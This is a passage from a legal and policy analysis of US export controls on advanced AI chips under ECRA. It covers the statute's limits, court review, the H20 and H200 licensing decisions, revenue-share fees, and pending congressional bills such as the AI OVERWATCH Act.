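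The general control authority also has safeguards, though weaker ones. Section 1754 requires a process for assessing whether foreign suppliers offer comparable items, and the Act's statement of policy calls for continuing evaluation of the effect on US technological leadership. Using this authority mainly meant losing the comment period before a control takes effect and the three-year timetable for seeking allied agreement. The chips still count as critical technologies under the CFIUS statute, because BIS controlled them for "regional stability", one of the reasons for control that the statute covers.

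### Does the Act reach a factory in Taiwan?

Teter argues that ECRA covers items already subject to US jurisdiction and created no new jurisdiction. US courts have long read ambiguous statutes so that they do not conflict with international law. International law allows a country to regulate foreigners abroad to protect its security, but Teter says the security reason must be genuine. On her reading, BIS can't claim authority over a foreign product merely because some US technology was used to make it.

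She mainly criticises the rules tied to the Entity List, including the one BIS created for the 28 organisations in October 2022. Because these rules do not limit the type of product, she argues, they could cover a robot vacuum cleaner. She cites Seagate, which made hard drives in Singapore and sold them to Huawei. The drives did not normally need a licence, but the company had made them partly with machines derived from listed US technology. Seagate agreed to pay about $300 million.

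BIS has a stronger argument for the A100. The Act expressly covers foreign persons, and when Congress adopted that language in 2018, it knew that the government had applied a foreign direct product rule since 1959. The older rule covered identified products made with US technology and bound for particular destinations, as does the rule for advanced chips. Teter herself treats the chip rule as limited to sensitive items. The history supports the Entity List rules less strongly, because BIS first dropped the limit on products in 2020, two years after Congress acted.

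### Is chip servicing a weapons activity?

The US-person control is the hardest part of the 2022 rule to defend from the statute's text. Section 1753 covers activities relating to "specific" weapons and programmes, but BIS required a licence even when the engineer could not determine what the chips were for. An engineer who repairs a deposition machine is several steps removed from a missile, since the machine makes chips, the chips go into a computer, and someone may use the computer to design the weapon. Section 1754 also permits a general notice only if an activity "involves" the relevant kinds of support, whereas BIS wrote that chip work "could involve" them.

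BIS can reply that section 1754 defines those kinds of support broadly. They include activities that "may support" the design, development or production of a listed weapon, and computer simulation is part of weapons design. That makes the control arguable, but the reading has no obvious limit, since supplying electricity to the factory may also support weapons design.

In December 2022 Congress widened section 1753's list from foreign military intelligence services to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". The change makes it easier to connect Chinese chip production to the list. But it did not make the same change to the weapons list in section 1754, and the notice power depends on that list.

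### What a court could do

A company that wanted to test these arguments would face a very demanding standard. In the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, where Commerce had put it over forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that section 1754 allowed listings only for threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, because the section's provision on the list mentions those threats and not human rights.

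The court held that ECRA rules out ordinary review under the APA. A company can still claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but only a violation of a "clear and mandatory" limit will sustain that claim. The court found no such limit. Human rights are among the Act's stated purposes, and the court read the power to take "any other action" as permission to list companies over human rights. It also gave the executive extra deference on foreign affairs. The case was an appeal over a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that the company was unlikely to win.

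The same reasoning would make the Section 1758 objection very hard to win, since nothing in that section forbids using other powers. Teter calls the court's reading of "any other action" poor and thinks other courts could reject it, but she still considers a challenge to the foreign direct product rules unlikely to succeed. A company could also contest a penalty, but it would have to risk one first.

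Recent changes in administrative law may help challengers less than they seem to. Moloney (2025) worries about what a wider rollback of agency power means for BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security". In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but it based that decision on the APA's judicial review provisions, from which section 1762 exempts ECRA. In 2025 the Court reaffirmed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* that *ultra vires* review is very narrow.

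Challengers have had more success seeking BIS's records. WorldECR (2025) reported that a federal judge found BIS had not justified withholding documents about its decision to add the Chinese memory maker YMTC to the Entity List. The case concerned freedom of information and did not address the listing itself.

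## Who may relax the controls, and what Congress can do about it

BIS can relax the chip controls as quickly as it imposed them, because the general control authority covers both and neither requires public comment first. A company that loses business to a new control has a reason to sue. But when BIS loosens a control, the buyer and seller both gain, and a citizen who thinks the country is less safe would struggle to show the personal harm that a federal court requires.

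ECRA sets some minimum controls, but they do not cover AI chips bound for China. The compulsory licence in Section 1758 does not apply because BIS issued the chip rules under other powers. Section 1754 requires a licence for items that could significantly help the armed forces of a country on the State Department's list of terrorism sponsors, which does not include China. Commerce must notify Congress 30 days before granting such a licence.

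### From the Diffusion Rule to the H200

The Trump administration used this freedom first on the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, issue a replacement and not enforce the existing text in the meantime. The announcement did not itself rescind the rule. In a July 2026 press release, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats called the move an "attempted rescission" and complained that BIS had still not issued the replacement. A decision not to enforce a rule does not amend the EAR, so the duty to notify Congress of amendments does not apply.

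Nvidia's H20 shows how much BIS can do without publishing anything. Nvidia built the chip for China after the October 2023 rule. Its processing score is about half the 4,800 threshold, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences. The first ones arrived in August, on the understanding that the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue. AMD, Nvidia's main US competitor, accepted the same terms for its MI308.

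The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times that of the A100. In December 2025, some weeks after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

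| Chip | Processing score | Memory speed (GB/s) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licence required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Under the January rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers receive. BIS wrote these conditions itself and can change them.

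PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports figures on how BIS applied the policy, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. The approved chips were not necessarily sold. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and the Defense Department has linked both companies to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

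Nvidia then stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan. The Hopper generation includes the H20 and the H200. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors about the halt on 17 November and said the company had sold $2.4 billion of the chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. The halt was Nvidia's decision, and BIS has kept its policy. On 20 November a BIS spokesperson still cited the January rule as the basis for H200 licensing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place."

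### Is a share of the revenue a forbidden fee?

Section 1756(c) of ECRA bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. On a narrow reading, this covers only what an agency charges for handling paperwork, whereas Nvidia would owe the 15 percent only after it had a licence and had sold chips. The administration could add that section 1754 allows conditions on licences and that both companies agreed to these terms.

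The broader reading relies on the words "in connection with". BIS considers an application to decide whether to grant it. If a promise to pay affects that decision, the payment is connected with the application, whenever the money arrives. It would also be strange for Congress to forbid a $100 filing charge but allow a charge of hundreds of millions of dollars.

The broader reading fits the text better, but it requires evidence that the licences depended on the payment. Trump supplied some in August 2025, when he told reporters that he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent in return for his approval and had settled for 15. The payment may also be unconstitutional, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported cargo because it rose with the value of the goods and did not match the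 services exporters received. A share of revenue also rises with the value of the goods and is not based on services to the exporter.

The administration changed the method for the H200. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The January rule's testing requirement brings chips made in Taiwan into the country, where customs can charge an import duty under a different law. That makes both objections harder to sustain, although a critic could answer that the chips are imported only to be re-exported.

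The fee ban is one of ECRA's clearest limits, so a breach of it is more likely than most to meet the D.C. Circuit's requirement of a "clear and mandatory" violation. But the companies that pay the fees wanted the licences, so they have little reason to sue.

### What Commerce must tell Congress

Section 1761(h) gives Congress access to information that the government has obtained under the export control regulations, including licence applications and other records that the public cannot see. Commerce must provide it when the chair or the ranking minority member of a responsible committee asks, so a single senator from the opposition can make the request without a vote. The section sets no deadline for Commerce to respond and no penalty if it refuses. Members may not publish what companies supplied in confidence unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret is against the national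 interest.

Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, invoked this duty on 23 July 2026 in a letter to Kessler about the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. She argued that by abandoning the Diffusion Rule, BIS had also disabled the rule meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through intermediaries. Huawei had obtained potentially millions of chips from TSMC this way.

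Suppose a shell company that secretly works for a Chinese chip designer orders processors from TSMC, for delivery to a country that the October 2023 licence requirement does not cover. TSMC must presume that the processors are restricted AI chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, restricted chips needed a licence for almost any destination, so the order would have gone to BIS. If BIS does not enforce that requirement, the presumption has no effect on this order, because restricted chips can go to that country without a licence. The law still requires a licence if the buyer's parent company is Chinese, but TSMC may not know that it is.

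Warren complained that Kessler had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. BIS could close much of the gap without writing a new rule by enforcing that requirement against foundries' customers. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply to her letter, and even a full answer would not close the gap until BIS acted.

The committee as a whole can compel testimony. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

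### Writing a minimum into law

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican on the committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) on 30 April 2026. The original cosponsors included Warren, two other Democrats, and the Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts. According to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), the bill requires a licence before anyone exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip to a "country of concern", and forbids blanket approvals. The countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. BIS already requires such licences for China, but under this bill it could no longer drop the requirement by itself.

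The version in the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 goes further. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to these countries for at least 18 months, turning the administration's present policy into law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Congress would also have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, presumably including the H200.

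The ban would bind the executive more tightly than the 30-day review. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure that the President can veto. Opponents of an H200 licence that the President favoured would therefore need two-thirds of both chambers to stop it. The review would give them notice and time to object, which they lack now, while the ban would apply without a further vote.

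Two other bills would join it in the defense package. Cotton's Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act, which Ricketts leads, covers chipmaking machines. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with US controls, which would then apply to their companies' equipment. Negotiators softened the rules on servicing, so the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban.

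Rented computing power is harder to control under ECRA because the chip never moves. A Chinese developer can train a model on processors in Malaysia without exporting, re-exporting or transferring anything. The November 2026 BIS rule deals with this indirectly, by restricting the chips that go to such data centres. Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania has backed language on remote access in the defense bill. In the House, John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer proposed in June that US cloud companies verify their customers' identities and find out whether specified foreign entities are using their services to train AI models (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, 2026).

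Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner have proposed a package of four bills on enforcement, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). One would double the time limit for bringing cases under ECRA to ten years, because smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover.

### The bill's progress and the December hearing

As in 2018, the sponsors tried to pass their measure as part of the annual defense bill. They had reason to be cautious, because Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's bill. Banks announced in July that his text was in the Senate version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That same week, Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass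 defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The bill made no further progress before the November elections.

By late November Republican support was growing and a veto-proof majority was possible, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. On 3 December Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs Senate Banking, first signalled his support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. On 7 December the measures were still not law, and Banks was urging the Senate to pass them.

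Scott endorsed the bills shortly before opening a hearing with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as the only witness. Huang had stepped down in November amid allegations about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling investigation, but had since returned. He told the committee he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. A Justice Department official told Newsweek the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

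Much of the questioning concerned smuggling. A ban on licences would not stop it, because smugglers do not apply for licences, and Cotton's tracking requirement is more relevant. Huang said Nvidia had developed its own software to locate chips, but that some customers and countries might refuse it. Katie Britt of Alabama asked about legal sales. Huang answered that older American chips should be free to compete abroad if the government permits it, a position Britt called "totally unacceptable."

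### Flexibility or a fixed minimum

Huang has long argued that market share is itself a national interest. In April he said that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", since Chinese suppliers would fill the gap. Industry groups make a related argument about allies. In a September letter quoted in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), they warned that tracking rules would reinforce a belief that US products "cannot be trusted". The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act, and Beijing says such measures would disrupt global supply chains. The White House says it already runs the most rigorous export control regime in modern history.

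Technical change is another argument for discretion. The score of 4,800 was that of a leading chip in 2022, and three years later Nvidia's best products scored several times higher. A number in a statute can stay there long after the best chips have passed it, while BIS can revise its own figures in weeks.

Supporters of the bills reply that the same discretion turns security controls into bargaining tools. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", and Warren argued that Congress should set the policy by legislation rather than leave it to talks that include technology executives. Banks, who shares few of their other views, wants the minimum written into law now. The H20 case supports their account of how decisions were made, because the government treated the chip as too dangerous to sell freely in April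 2025 and was discussing its own share of the proceeds by August. The case is weaker evidence that the sales did serious harm, because the chip was well below the general performance limit.

Under the ban itself, the administration would keep most of the flexibility it says it needs. The ban covers chips that BIS already refuses to license, leaves the H200 to case-by-case review and can lapse after 18 months, before the definition is much out of date. But the President would lose the option of offering Blackwell chips to China in a negotiation. Trump raised that possibility in August 2025, when he said he might allow a version with 30 to 50 percent less performance. If Congress passes the ban in December 2026, it would last until at least the middle of 2028.
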